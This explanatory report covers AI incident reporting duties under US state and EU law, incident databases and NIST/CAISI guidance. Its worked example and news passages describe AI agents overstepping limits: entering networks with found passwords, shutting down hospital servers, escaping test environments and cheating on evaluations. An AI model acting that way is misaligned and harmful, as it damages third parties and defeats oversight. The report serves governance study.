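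Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard, reasoning that developers will offer the same models everywhere. That is true of the definition, but the deadlines differ, and so do the events that start them. In California, the deadline runs from when the developer "discovers" the incident. In New York, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), it runs from when the developer reaches "the determination" that a critical safety incident occurred. In Illinois, it runs from when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred. Illinois and New York both allow 72 hours, but the Illinois rule is stricter because a company could delay a determination by investigating slowly and cannot so easily delay knowing the facts.

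### What federal law covers

The United States has no general federal duty to report an AI incident. Several older duties can catch one if it happens to fall within their subject:

- A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material.
- Hospitals and manufacturers must report deaths linked to medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration.
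- Carmakers and operators must report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance.
- Under a 2022 law, operators of critical infrastructure will have 72 hours to report substantial cyber incidents to the cybersecurity agency CISA, once the agency's implementing rule takes effect.

These rules leave out AI systems that cause harm without a security breach and outside a regulated product, such as a chatbot that encourages a suicide. If an AI agent breaks into another company, cybersecurity rules apply, but mostly to the victim, which may know only that somebody used a stolen password. The developer holds the logs that would explain the event, but no federal law requires it to hand them over, and the October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary.

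Congress has considered bills but has not closed the gap. The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which two senators introduced in 2024, proposed a voluntary database of AI security incidents and lapsed at the end of that Congress. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would have the Department of Energy test advanced models, which is different from reporting what they do after release. When he signed the Illinois law, Governor Pritzker complained that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Bills still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

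A federal law could add to the state duties or override them. California and Illinois have prepared for a third possibility, in which a developer satisfies the state by following an equivalent federal rule. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow that document instead, and any failure to do so violates state law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on the companies that choose it. Illinois also requires the federal document to mandate independent audits, so one that satisfies California might not satisfy Illinois.

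### When several European laws apply

In the EU a single failure can also be a cybersecurity incident, a leak of personal data or a fault in a medical device, and each has its own law:

- NIS2, the directive on the security of essential services, gives hospitals, energy companies and others 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notice.
- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows 72 hours for reporting a personal data breach.
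- DORA, the regulation on digital resilience in finance, requires a first notice within four hours of a firm classifying an incident as major.
- The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements. Its reporting article has applied since 11 September 2026, as Prighter's *Chapter 8 (Art. 66 - 71)* shows, and gives manufacturers 24 hours to warn of a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting.

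Article 73 avoids some of this duplication. If a provider of a system in one of the Act's listed uses already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to AI in medical devices. If a diagnostic tool misses a tumour and the patient dies, the manufacturer reports the death under the medical device rules, but it uses Article 73 to report that the tool works worse for women in a way that breaches equality law. One fault could still require both reports, with different contents.

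The Commission proposed a broader remedy in November 2025, a single entry point for incident reports under several laws. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* names NIS2, the GDPR and DORA among them. This would save companies time, but they would still have to meet each law's separate definitions and deadlines. White & Case (2026) expected a limited effect because some duties would fall outside the system and regulators in different countries could still open parallel proceedings on the same facts. The proposal had not become law when the package's AI amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

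### A hospital death, deadline by deadline

An invented case shows how these rules work together. A large American frontier developer sells an agent in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, and has signed the EU code of practice. A logistics firm uses the agent to update its software. Nobody tells the agent to leave the firm's network, but it finds a password, enters the systems of a hospital in Ghent, Belgium, and shuts down several servers. The hospital diverts ambulances, and a patient dies on the longer journey. At 09:00 on Monday 1 February 2027, the hospital calls the developer with evidence that the agent was responsible.

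| Duty | Deadline | Recipient | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour notice in California and Illinois; New York has the same limit | Tuesday 2 February, 09:00 | A suitable authority, such as the police | Only if someone is still in imminent danger |
| EU code: critical infrastructure | Wednesday 3 February | AI Office | Only if the disruption was serious and irreversible |
| Illinois | Thursday 4 February, 09:00 | Emergency agency and attorney general | Yes, if the hospital's evidence supports a reasonable belief |
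| New York | Thursday 4 February, 09:00 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes, if the developer reaches its determination on Monday morning |
| EU code: cybersecurity breach | Saturday 6 February | AI Office | Probably, since the agent broke into a network |
| EU code: death | Thursday 11 February | AI Office | Yes |
| California | Tuesday 16 February | Office of Emergency Services | Yes |

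The dates don't count the Monday itself, and the hours run continuously. Under the EU's general rule on time limits, a period that would end on a weekend continues to the next working day, which would move the Saturday deadline to Monday 8 February. It is unclear whether that rule applies to a voluntary code, so a careful developer would not rely on it.

The three state duties apply even though the hospital is in Belgium, because the statutes cover any critical safety incident "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, wherever the harm occurs. The event qualifies as a loss of control that caused a death. The developer could object that the longer ambulance journey caused the death, or that an agent using a password it found isn't out of control. Illinois's Act does not define "loss of control", so it is not yet clear whether the second argument would succeed. It would be stronger if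 a hidden instruction had directed the agent.

The 24-hour duty depends on whether the danger continues on Monday morning. If the agent is still running, or other patients depend on the servers it shut down, the developer should call the Belgian police that day. If the hospital has recovered and the developer has switched the agent off, the longer deadlines apply.

Suppose the developer had received only a vague complaint on Monday, and its engineers had confirmed the agent's role from the logs at 15:00 on Friday 5 February. New York's 72 hours would end at 15:00 on Monday 8 February. Illinois's deadline would depend on when the engineers had seen enough to form a reasonable belief, which might have been Wednesday.

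The rules differ even more after the first notices. If the parties resolve the incident on Friday 12 February, the code requires a final report with a root cause analysis by Tuesday 13 April. None of the three states' incident forms calls for one.

Several other duties do not reach the developer:

- Article 73 does not apply because the incident comes ten months before the first high-risk rules. It might not apply in 2028 either, because a general-purpose agent that updates software is not, on that ground alone, a high-risk system.
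- The American disclosure rule for listed companies concerns incidents on systems that the company owns or uses. The agent damaged the hospital's systems, so the four-business-day deadline, which would have been Friday 5 February, probably never starts.
- The 2022 federal law on critical infrastructure covers operators in the United States, and DORA covers financial firms.
- The Cyber Resilience Act probably does not apply, because no attacker exploited a weakness in the agent and its own security stayed intact.

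The hospital must also report. If it too learned of the intrusion at 09:00 on Monday, NIS2 requires it to send the Belgian cybersecurity authority an early warning by 09:00 on Tuesday and a fuller notice by 09:00 on Thursday. If patients' records were lost or inaccessible, it must also notify the data protection authority by Thursday. The AI Office and the cybersecurity authority would then each have only part of the account, and neither the code's deadline rules nor NIS2's provide a common reference number for the two reports.

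If the patient had reached the other hospital safely and nobody else had been hurt, most of the American reporting duties would not apply. The loss of control would have caused neither death nor injury, so the three states would require a report only if the agent had also deceived its developer in a dangerous way. The EU code would probably still require one because of the cybersecurity breach.

### Notices and penalties so far

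There is no official count yet of the notices filed under these laws. California's first report is due on 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* listed due dates up to 2038 and showed no report filed for any of them. New York's annual reports begin in 2028, and Illinois's begin by 1 January 2029.

California's report will contain anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed since its previous report. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public, so its total could leave out some of the reports it received. Few companies train models above the threshold, so if the office has only two or three incidents to describe, it may have to withhold nearly all the details to keep the companies anonymous. A total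 of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that the definition is narrow, or that somebody failed to report.

Authorities have had little time to enforce these rules. California's *SB 53* lets the state's attorney general seek civil penalties, but it had been in force for less than a year by late 2026. To penalize a developer that kept an incident quiet, the attorney general would first have to learn of it, perhaps from an employee or the victim. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences even a properly filed report will have.

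The AI Office's enforcement against the systems it supervises will be easier to follow, because the Omnibus requires the office to publish its decisions on fines and binding commitments, including the companies' names and the main content of each decision. The office has five years to act from the date of an infringement, or from the end of a continuing one.

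## Do collected reports lead to learning?

The new reporting laws have not yet produced public data, so most of what researchers know about AI incidents comes from voluntary collections built largely from news stories. These collections show what can go wrong with AI systems but are much less reliable on how often it happens. Older industries have found that good records make little difference unless somebody analyses them and can act on the results.

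### How the collections gather records

Human editors decide whether each report sent to the AI Incident Database describes an incident. McGregor counted 6,173 reports in May 2026, and by mid-November the database had reached incident number 1828. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent 84% of all submissions, mostly by passing on articles they happened to read.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* relies on software instead. It takes clusters of news articles from a commercial service, and a language model labels each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither. When its newest entry was dated 2 December 2026, the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Some of the hazards are only warnings, such as Elon Musk's remarks on human extinction or a former OpenAI researcher's forecast of a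 collapse in asset prices.

The monitor also splits some events into several entries, because it may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate events. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for cases of chatbots and self-harm in the United States in 2025 and found 77 matches, but only three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

AIAAIC takes public submissions and filters them before publishing, much as the AI Incident Database does. The MIT tracker only classifies the AI Incident Database's records, so it has the same gaps. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot comparing eight language models with expert reviewers. Such a test can improve the labels, but it cannot reveal incidents missing from the database.

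According to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident must pass six stages to enter a public database. Somebody must notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part and keep a record. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. If a dramatic robotaxi crash has a 90% chance of passing each stage, it has about a 53% chance of entering the database. A harm with a 50% chance at each stage has less than a 2% chance of entering.

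The harms most likely to go unrecorded are slow, spread over many people and far from the English-language press. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone having described the pattern.

Editors' interests also affect the record. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incident numbers that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, because Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed reports of manipulated media around the country's election and searched back through the local press. He warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs. His search did record events that the international press had mostly ignored.

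Each entry counts as one incident, so an autonomous bus that hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, without injuring anyone adds as much to the total as a romance scam in Taiwan that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people.

### Why a rising total is hard to interpret

The AI Incident Database is growing faster. An earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covered 101 new incident IDs for August to October 2025, compared with the 148 for May to July 2026. The database then added about 210 more by mid-November.

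*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) explains why nobody can tell from such figures whether AI is becoming more dangerous. To get a rate, an analyst has to divide the number of harms by a denominator, the number of opportunities for harm to occur. The invented figures below show four ways in which 100 reports could become 200.

| | Uses | Failures per 10,000 uses | Failures | Share reported | Reports |
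|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year: system fails more often | 10 million | 2 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year: more use | 20 million | 1 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year: more reporting | 10 million | 1 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Second year: much more use of a safer system | 40 million | 0.5 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |

In the last row, the risk per use is half what it was, but the number of failures has doubled. The risk per use matters more to a regulator deciding whether the product is defective, and the number of failures matters more to one deciding how many investigators to hire.

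The OECD notes that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. This comparison adjusts for journalists' growing interest in AI, but the volume of AI news is a poor measure of how much people use AI. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. The shares add up to 100%, so one theme's share can fall because another theme has grown, even if the harm continues at the same rate.

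For many uses of AI, the denominator is unknown or disputed. For deepfakes, it could be the number of files made or the number of people who see them, and no register records either number. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but the useful figure for recruitment would be the number of hiring decisions that AI influenced, which employers do not have to disclose.

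Health care offers several possible denominators. Suppose a hospital links 12 injuries in a year to its AI tools:

- If the tools produced 3 million outputs, most of which no clinician read, the rate is 4 injuries per million outputs.
- If clinicians responded to 60,000 AI recommendations, the rate is 200 per million recommendations.
- If AI played some part in 20,000 patient encounters, the rate is 600 per million encounters.

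A supplier would probably prefer to quote the first figure. Santoro thinks hospitals could count AI-assisted decisions if their record systems consistently flagged them. Even then, the rate would not show that AI caused the injuries, because that requires a comparison with care given without AI. He also wants hospitals to calculate rates separately by race, gender and insurance status, since an acceptable average can hide a poor result for one group.

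### Crashes per mile

Santoro regards autonomous vehicles as the one AI field in which the denominator problem largely does not exist. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report a self-driving vehicle's crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash had one of these results:

- a death or a hospital admission;
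- a collision with a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian;
- an airbag deployment;
- a vehicle that had to be towed away;
- property damage of a specified kind.

The agency recorded 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of them involving property damage and no injury. Over the same period, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the distance these vehicles drove in the United States rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles. The crash rate therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, although the total nearly doubled.

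The mileage is less certain than Santoro implies. An industry association estimates it once a year, and its reporting years don't match calendar years. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues divided the distance published by Waymo, the largest operator, by Waymo's share of the market. They averaged two figures for that share, 49% of the miles and 68% of the crash reports. A share of crashes is a doubtful measure of a share of miles. But using 49% alone gives about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and using 68% alone gives about 7.5. Both are below 9.4, so the rate fell whichever share is used.

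The reporting criteria do not mention fault, so a robotaxi hit by a careless driver can appear in the count. NHTSA also warns that two companies may report the same crash. A lower crash rate does not prove the vehicles improved, because the rate would also fall if operators added most of their new miles on easier roads.

### Estimating trends from partial data

Mengesha and colleagues designed a three-step method for tracking changes in harms that nobody counts directly. It compares two periods so that a constant reporting bias cancels out. If one in twenty harms reaches a database in both years and the number of records doubles, the number of harms has also doubled.

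1. The analyst writes a precise question that states who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event counts, and over what period.
2. The analyst estimates harm and exposure in each period. The best evidence is a direct count from an authoritative source, followed by a combination of partial sources, and then by a range from experts. If the experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. Incident databases usually supply only a minimum figure for harm.
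3. The analyst divides the growth in harm by the growth in exposure. A result above 1 means that each exposure has become more harmful. The two trends together then determine the category.

| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Continued close monitoring |
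| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protection for the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continuation of existing measures |
| Unclassifiable | Unclear or flat in at least one column | Unclear or flat in at least one column | Better data |

The analyst also gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 on an estimate of 1,000 means a 95% chance that the true value lies between 500 and 2,000. A computer draws many random values from these ranges and works out how often each category results. The factors are rough judgements, so the percentages look more precise than they are.

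For autonomous vehicles, the result was 91% Mitigating, 7% Unclassifiable and 2% Escalating. For chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues examined how often the systems encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when US users sought support. They estimated that these conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that harmful replies rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful share fell from 60% to about a third, and the result was 59% Mitigating, 32% Unclassifiable and 10% Escalating.

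A search of the AI Incident Database on the same question found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. Someone with only those records would have seen a sixfold increase, even though the problem may have been getting less common per conversation.

The chatbot estimate is weak, however, because it depends on OpenAI's own figures for how many users show signs of suicidal planning and how well its models respond in difficult conversations. Mengesha and colleagues applied those figures to every chatbot, including companion services that are popular with teenagers and designed to agree with their users. If other companies improved less than OpenAI, the share of harmful replies fell less than the estimate suggests. The label "Mitigating" could also mislead, since the estimated number of harmful replies rose by two thirds.

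Three other cases were unclassifiable:

- **AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms.** In Verizon's annual reports, confirmed data breaches rose by about 40% across the financial sector but fell from 117 to 50 among large firms, probably because the organisations supplying the data changed. Nobody knows how many attacks failed.
- **Wrongful arrests after a facial recognition error.** The American Civil Liberties Union has documented about two cases a year, and nobody systematically counts the searches that state and local police run.
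- **Deepfake investment scams.** Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, but surveys suggest that only about 5% of fraud victims complain to an official or consumer body. The number of attempted scams is unknown.

Better incident reports would only partly help to classify trends. People file reports when something goes wrong, so even a perfect reporting standard would leave out the uses that went well. Most trends will stay unclassifiable unless providers also publish usage figures.

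### What other industries show

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. It describes each reporting system by seven design choices.

| Design choice | Options | Experience in other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Few systems achieve both, because the threat of a penalty discourages candid reports |
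| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, outside observers or governments | The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Most systems do not cover both safety and rights |
| How far the risk developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody |
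| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandates generally cover deaths, serious injuries and other grave events |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Individuals fear reprisals, but investigators cannot easily follow up an anonymous report |
| Action after a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | 22 US agencies impose at least 45 cyber reporting requirements, which makes it hard to combine the data |

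Some of this research measures whether reporting reduces harm. Kesari found that state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the attorney general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10%, perhaps because having to disclose breaches gave companies more reason to prevent them. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw about 13% fewer complaints about breaches. Complaints are an imperfect measure of identity theft, but these results suggest that the wording of a reporting law can affect how many people are harmed.

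In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. Someone harmed by an AI system is therefore likely to complain to the deployer, but no AI reporting duty now in force requires deployers to pass the complaint on.

### Aviation's confidential reports

People who want a voluntary reporting system for AI often recommend the US Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model. Pilots and other aviation workers have sent it more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator. NASA has no power to punish an airline or a pilot, and it removes identifying details from the reports. With certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports in enforcement. The industry also took part early in the system's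 design.

The system regularly publicises safety hazards and has uncovered information that no other source provided. It cannot measure how often those hazards occur, because workers choose what to report. A rise in reports could be good news if it means workers trust the system more.

The rail industry's version shows that the design is not enough by itself. NASA also runs the Confidential Close Call Reporting System for railways, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies have taken part, and some left because they thought it was ineffective.

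AI companies may be just as reluctant, since they compete intensely and have been unwilling to share details of their models and training data. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on trade unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. AI incidents also occur in hospitals, banks and schools, whose staff have no common profession or regulator. And if the few large developers worked as closely with their regulator as airlines do with the FAA, they might gain too much influence over it.

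### Medical device reports

Medical device makers must report by law, and according to one analysis they submit about 90% of the reports in the main database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This duty gives the FDA a steady supply of cases, but the doctors, nurses and patients who see the harm first report few of them directly. Manufacturers can report only the failures they hear about, so the total probably falls well short of the true number of failures.

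Fear of lawsuits can discourage clinicians and companies from disclosing incidents. In one survey of health care workers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in court. Some manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects out of public view, and firms that expect litigation may deliberately document less.

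Under-reporting is likely to be worse for devices that contain AI, because a wrong suggestion from software can look like the clinician's own mistake. Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database added an allegation that an AI-enabled surgical navigation system had contributed to a patient's stroke in May 2023, about three years earlier.

Incomplete reports can still warn a regulator about a fault, sometimes after only a few cases, but they are a poor basis for comparing products.

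### From a report to a safer system

Somebody has to work out why an incident happened before others can learn from it. In US transport, the National Transportation Safety Board does this. It has investigators but no regulatory power, and it lets outside experts and companies take part. Companies have a reason to cooperate because taking part gives them access to information about the incident.

Nobody has an equivalent role for AI, and researchers have not yet agreed on methods of investigation. Public records also often lack the necessary facts. For example, in late October 2026, AI agents run by the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch had not verified which models or developers were involved, so its report names none, and a developer reading it cannot tell whether its own model needs attention.

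Reporters also need to see results. The railway companies that left the close-call system thought it was ineffective, whereas aviation workers regularly receive warnings based on what they and their colleagues have reported. An AI reporting office could tell each reporter what it found and send a short warning to other users of the same system. That takes staff, and an office that has money only for a web form will probably lose its reporters.

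Finally, someone must be able to require repairs. During NHTSA investigations, some car manufacturers denied that defects existed or gave confusing answers, and one later recalled vehicles for faults it had said were unrelated to safety. A body that relied on manufacturers' goodwill might have got no further. But regulators sometimes avoid seeking reports that could make them look bad, and people are less willing to admit mistakes to an office that can fine them. In aviation, NASA therefore collects the confidential reports, while the FAA keeps its power to make and enforce rules.

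McGregor notes that collecting reports of AI accidents is politically difficult because the same data can improve a product and support a lawsuit against its maker. He suggests that governments have their own interest in collecting this data because they use a lot of AI. A tax office or public hospital would be a practical place to begin. It could log how often its staff use each tool and how often the tool fails, then calculate failure rates, which collections based on press reports cannot provide.

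## What does the US centre, CAISI, do?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced AI models for the US government and writes voluntary guidance for the companies that build and use them. It belongs to NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce, and has no power to make anyone report incidents. It is the obvious American candidate to maintain a reporting standard, because its staff see some models before release and the White House has told NIST to bring AI into the country's incident-response standards.

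### Three names in three years

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after the president signed an executive order on AI. Its job was to develop tests and guidance that would make advanced models safer. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let its staff examine their major new models before and after release.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI. The centre kept testing models, but its name no longer included "safety", and its priorities became national security and competition with other countries. It became industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing. Its duties also included assessing foreign models and arguing against foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome for American companies.

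Much of the technical work carried on. In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) credits CAISI with experiments on hijacking AI agents that date from January 2025, five months before the centre had that name. The same slides, from March 2026, give its focus areas:

- supporting the adoption of AI throughout the US economy;
- shaping the international environment in favour of American AI;
- tracking competition with China;
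- supporting the secure deployment of American AI;
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

Incidents that harm the public are not on the list, although secure deployment could cover some of them.

In autumn 2026 CAISI became CAISSI, following the order that replaced "AI" with "SI" in official writing. The centre's main publication under the new name is still voluntary guidance.

### Access without authority

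Under its memoranda of understanding, CAISI's staff get access to models that most outsiders don't have, before and after release. Companies also waive their terms of service so that the staff can try to break the models' safeguards. The centre shares its results confidentially, partly to help improve those safeguards. Agreements with other organisations, such as METR and RAND, give it private test sets and data. More than 290 organisations belong to NIST's AI consortium.

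The centre also chairs a government taskforce on the national security risks of AI. Its members include CISA, the NSA, the Departments of Energy and War, and the National Institutes of Health, so CAISI would already have contacts at the relevant agencies if it learned of an incident involving a biological weapon.

CAISI's work depends on cooperation. NIST is not a regulator, and CAISI cannot write binding rules, inspect a company or fine one. If a developer's agents broke into another firm's systems and the developer kept quiet, CAISI could not order the developer to hand over the logs. A state attorney general might penalise the developer, but only if the event met the state's narrow definition of an incident.

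NIST's slides give neither a headcount nor a budget for the centre. They do suggest that hiring is difficult, because NIST asked the committee how to recruit talented AI researchers faster. Staffing matters for a reporting standard because people have to read the reports, answer questions about the form and revise it.

### The Action Plan and the May workshop

The centre's incident work began with the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended more than 90 actions and named NIST in over 25 of them. In the passage that Raunak and Cihon quoted to the workshop, the plan told NIST, including CAISI, to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to ensure that AI was covered by standards, best practices and response teams' technical equipment, such as the "fly-away kit" a team carries to the site of an incident. The aim was to limit the damage to critical services when AI systems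 fail.

The passage is about responding to incidents and contains no instruction to collect reports of them. NIST could complete the task by improving the manuals that response teams use, without receiving a single report.

NIST held its workshop on 14 May 2026. NIST's published programme listed speakers from the security firm CrowdStrike, Amazon's cloud business, the AI Incident Database, the Frontier Model Forum and Japan's AI Safety Institute. A representative of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into two months later, sat on a panel about responsibility for incidents in the era of AI agents.

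At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon announced two workstreams that the centre would share with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. One would update cybersecurity response practices to cover attacks on AI. The other would produce recommendations on AI misuse and malfunction, focusing on harm to national security and public safety.

The first could build on a long history. Nelson traced NIST's incident-response guidance to 1991 and its current main guide, SP 800-61, to 2004, with revisions in 2012 and 2025. The second had no comparable guide to revise, and its scope was narrower than the definitions in public archives. The harm in the hospital example might be too small to be a priority.

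### The reporting practices of October 2026

On 16 October the centre, the NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which covers agents that act outside their instructions. It was NIST's first guidance after the workshop, and it came from neither workstream. Several frontier companies had said that summer that their models escaped from test environments, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ExecutiveGov reports that members of Task Group 8, a part of NIST's consortium that works on monitoring and containing agents, commented on the text.

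Seven of the ten practices cover preparation, monitoring, containment and recovery, and the other three cover reporting. Some of the preparation also helps with reporting. The agencies advise developers to write down in advance what counts as an incident or a near miss and how severe each kind is, and to give outsiders a way to report problems to the developer.

| Recipient | What the agencies advise | Status |
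|---|---|---|
| Affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited; give their response teams timelines and transcripts | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
| CISA, law enforcement and other authorities | Make every report that existing law requires | Mandatory where a law applies |
| CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | Share information on control incidents and near misses, including what the agent did and why | Voluntary, after any mandatory report |
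| The public | Disclose details where appropriate, as early as feasible | Voluntary, unless a law requires it |

In a hypothetical evaluation, an agent finds a password on a university's server and uses it to enter a software company's network. According to National Law Review, the advice covers third parties that were not the final target, so the developer should notify the university as well as the software company. The university can then change the password, and the software company can use the transcript, a record of the agent's steps, to see which files the agent opened. The agencies also want the developer to share lessons with others in the supply chain, such as the firm that ran the evaluation.

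The developer then makes any reports the law requires, though there may be none. The state laws probably do not apply because nobody was hurt. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA's reporting rule for critical infrastructure was still awaiting White House review in November. CISA had meanwhile added details to its form based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Those details would help describe the password theft, but would not explain why an agent stole the password with no attacker behind it.

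The voluntary report to CAISI and the NSA is meant to fill that gap. National Law Review says it should focus on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, not only the fact that a system was compromised. In this case the developer might write that the agent had been told to finish a test, that a faulty setting had left it connected to the internet, and that its recorded reasoning showed it looking for the answers. Another developer with the same faulty setting could then fix it.

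Because this last report is voluntary, a company can send it late or not at all without breaking a rule. The agencies also left severity scores for future work, so two developers might rate the same event differently. National Law Review notes that the document does not address legal privilege, which can keep a company's communications with its lawyers out of court, and suggests that companies run investigations under their lawyers' direction where appropriate. A company that follows this advice may also be slower to give a victim the full transcript.

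The security executive writing in TechRadar complains that the agencies wrote guidance for the laboratories but none for the victims. He says about half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party, and none of the victims he lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The advice to notify affected parties partly addresses this complaint. But a developer can notify them only after it has found out what happened, and he says Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

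### What the workshop report found

On 2 November, NIST published Internal Report 8621 on the May workshop. It records what participants said and how NIST intends to respond.

The US agencies' publications show why participants asked for consistent terms. Within six months NIST had used the overlapping categories "AI-induced incident", "SI control incident" and a wider one covering misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Four days after the October document appeared, NSA (2026) described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". The definition the NSA had just co-signed also covers actions that affect nobody outside the company. It refers to the limits set by the operator, who may not be the user. A developer that relied on the press release would report fewer incidents than one that used the co-signed definition.

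In response to the request for common formats, NIST will examine reporting needs and may update SP 800-150, its guide to sharing information about cyber threats. It has not committed to drafting a form, although the OECD and ETSI have already published their own.

Participants discussed evidence in the most detail. According to ExecutiveGov, they said that conventional monitoring of networks and devices may miss a hidden instruction or a change in a model's behaviour, so the relevant record may never exist. An AI system can also respond differently under similar conditions, which makes a failure hard to reproduce. If the hospital's assistant writes the wrong dose in one letter out of sixty, engineers who rerun it ten times may well see ten correct letters. They need the saved input, output and version number from the original letter.

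Another company often holds those records. A hospital may buy its AI assistant from a reseller, which rents computing from a cloud provider and a model from a developer. Participants therefore called for contracts that give the customer audit rights, prompt notice of incidents and a commitment to preserve evidence. They also recognised that the records can contain sensitive information. According to MeriTalk, it remains unresolved how to keep prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators while protecting the people mentioned in them.

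The planned revision of SP 800-61 may leave out incidents such as a chatbot's dangerous advice or a wrong dose, because Part B, which would cover them, is only a possibility. NIST also intends to review its guidance on logging and set up a community of interest to discuss cases and run exercises.

The plan has no deadlines. NIST took 13 years to go from the second version of SP 800-61 to the third, but it helped write the October practices within about three months of the Hugging Face break-in. A short voluntary document marked "Ver 1.0" is evidently much quicker to produce than a revision of the main guide.

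### Is CAISSI the right keeper?

CAISI's staff have studied how AI agents fail. They built a replica of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of invented files, and used it to test whether planted text could hijack an agent. They have also published research on how agents cheat in evaluations, which is close to what METR thought had happened in July. With that experience, they would know which records a report should preserve. With access to the model, they could also try to reproduce a reported failure, if the developer agreed.

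The evidence that companies trust the centre is weaker. They let it test their models, and its request for views on agent security drew about 400 submissions. But companies risk little by attending a workshop, joining a consortium or taking a test whose results stay confidential. Reporting their own failures is riskier, and there is no public sign yet of how many will do it.

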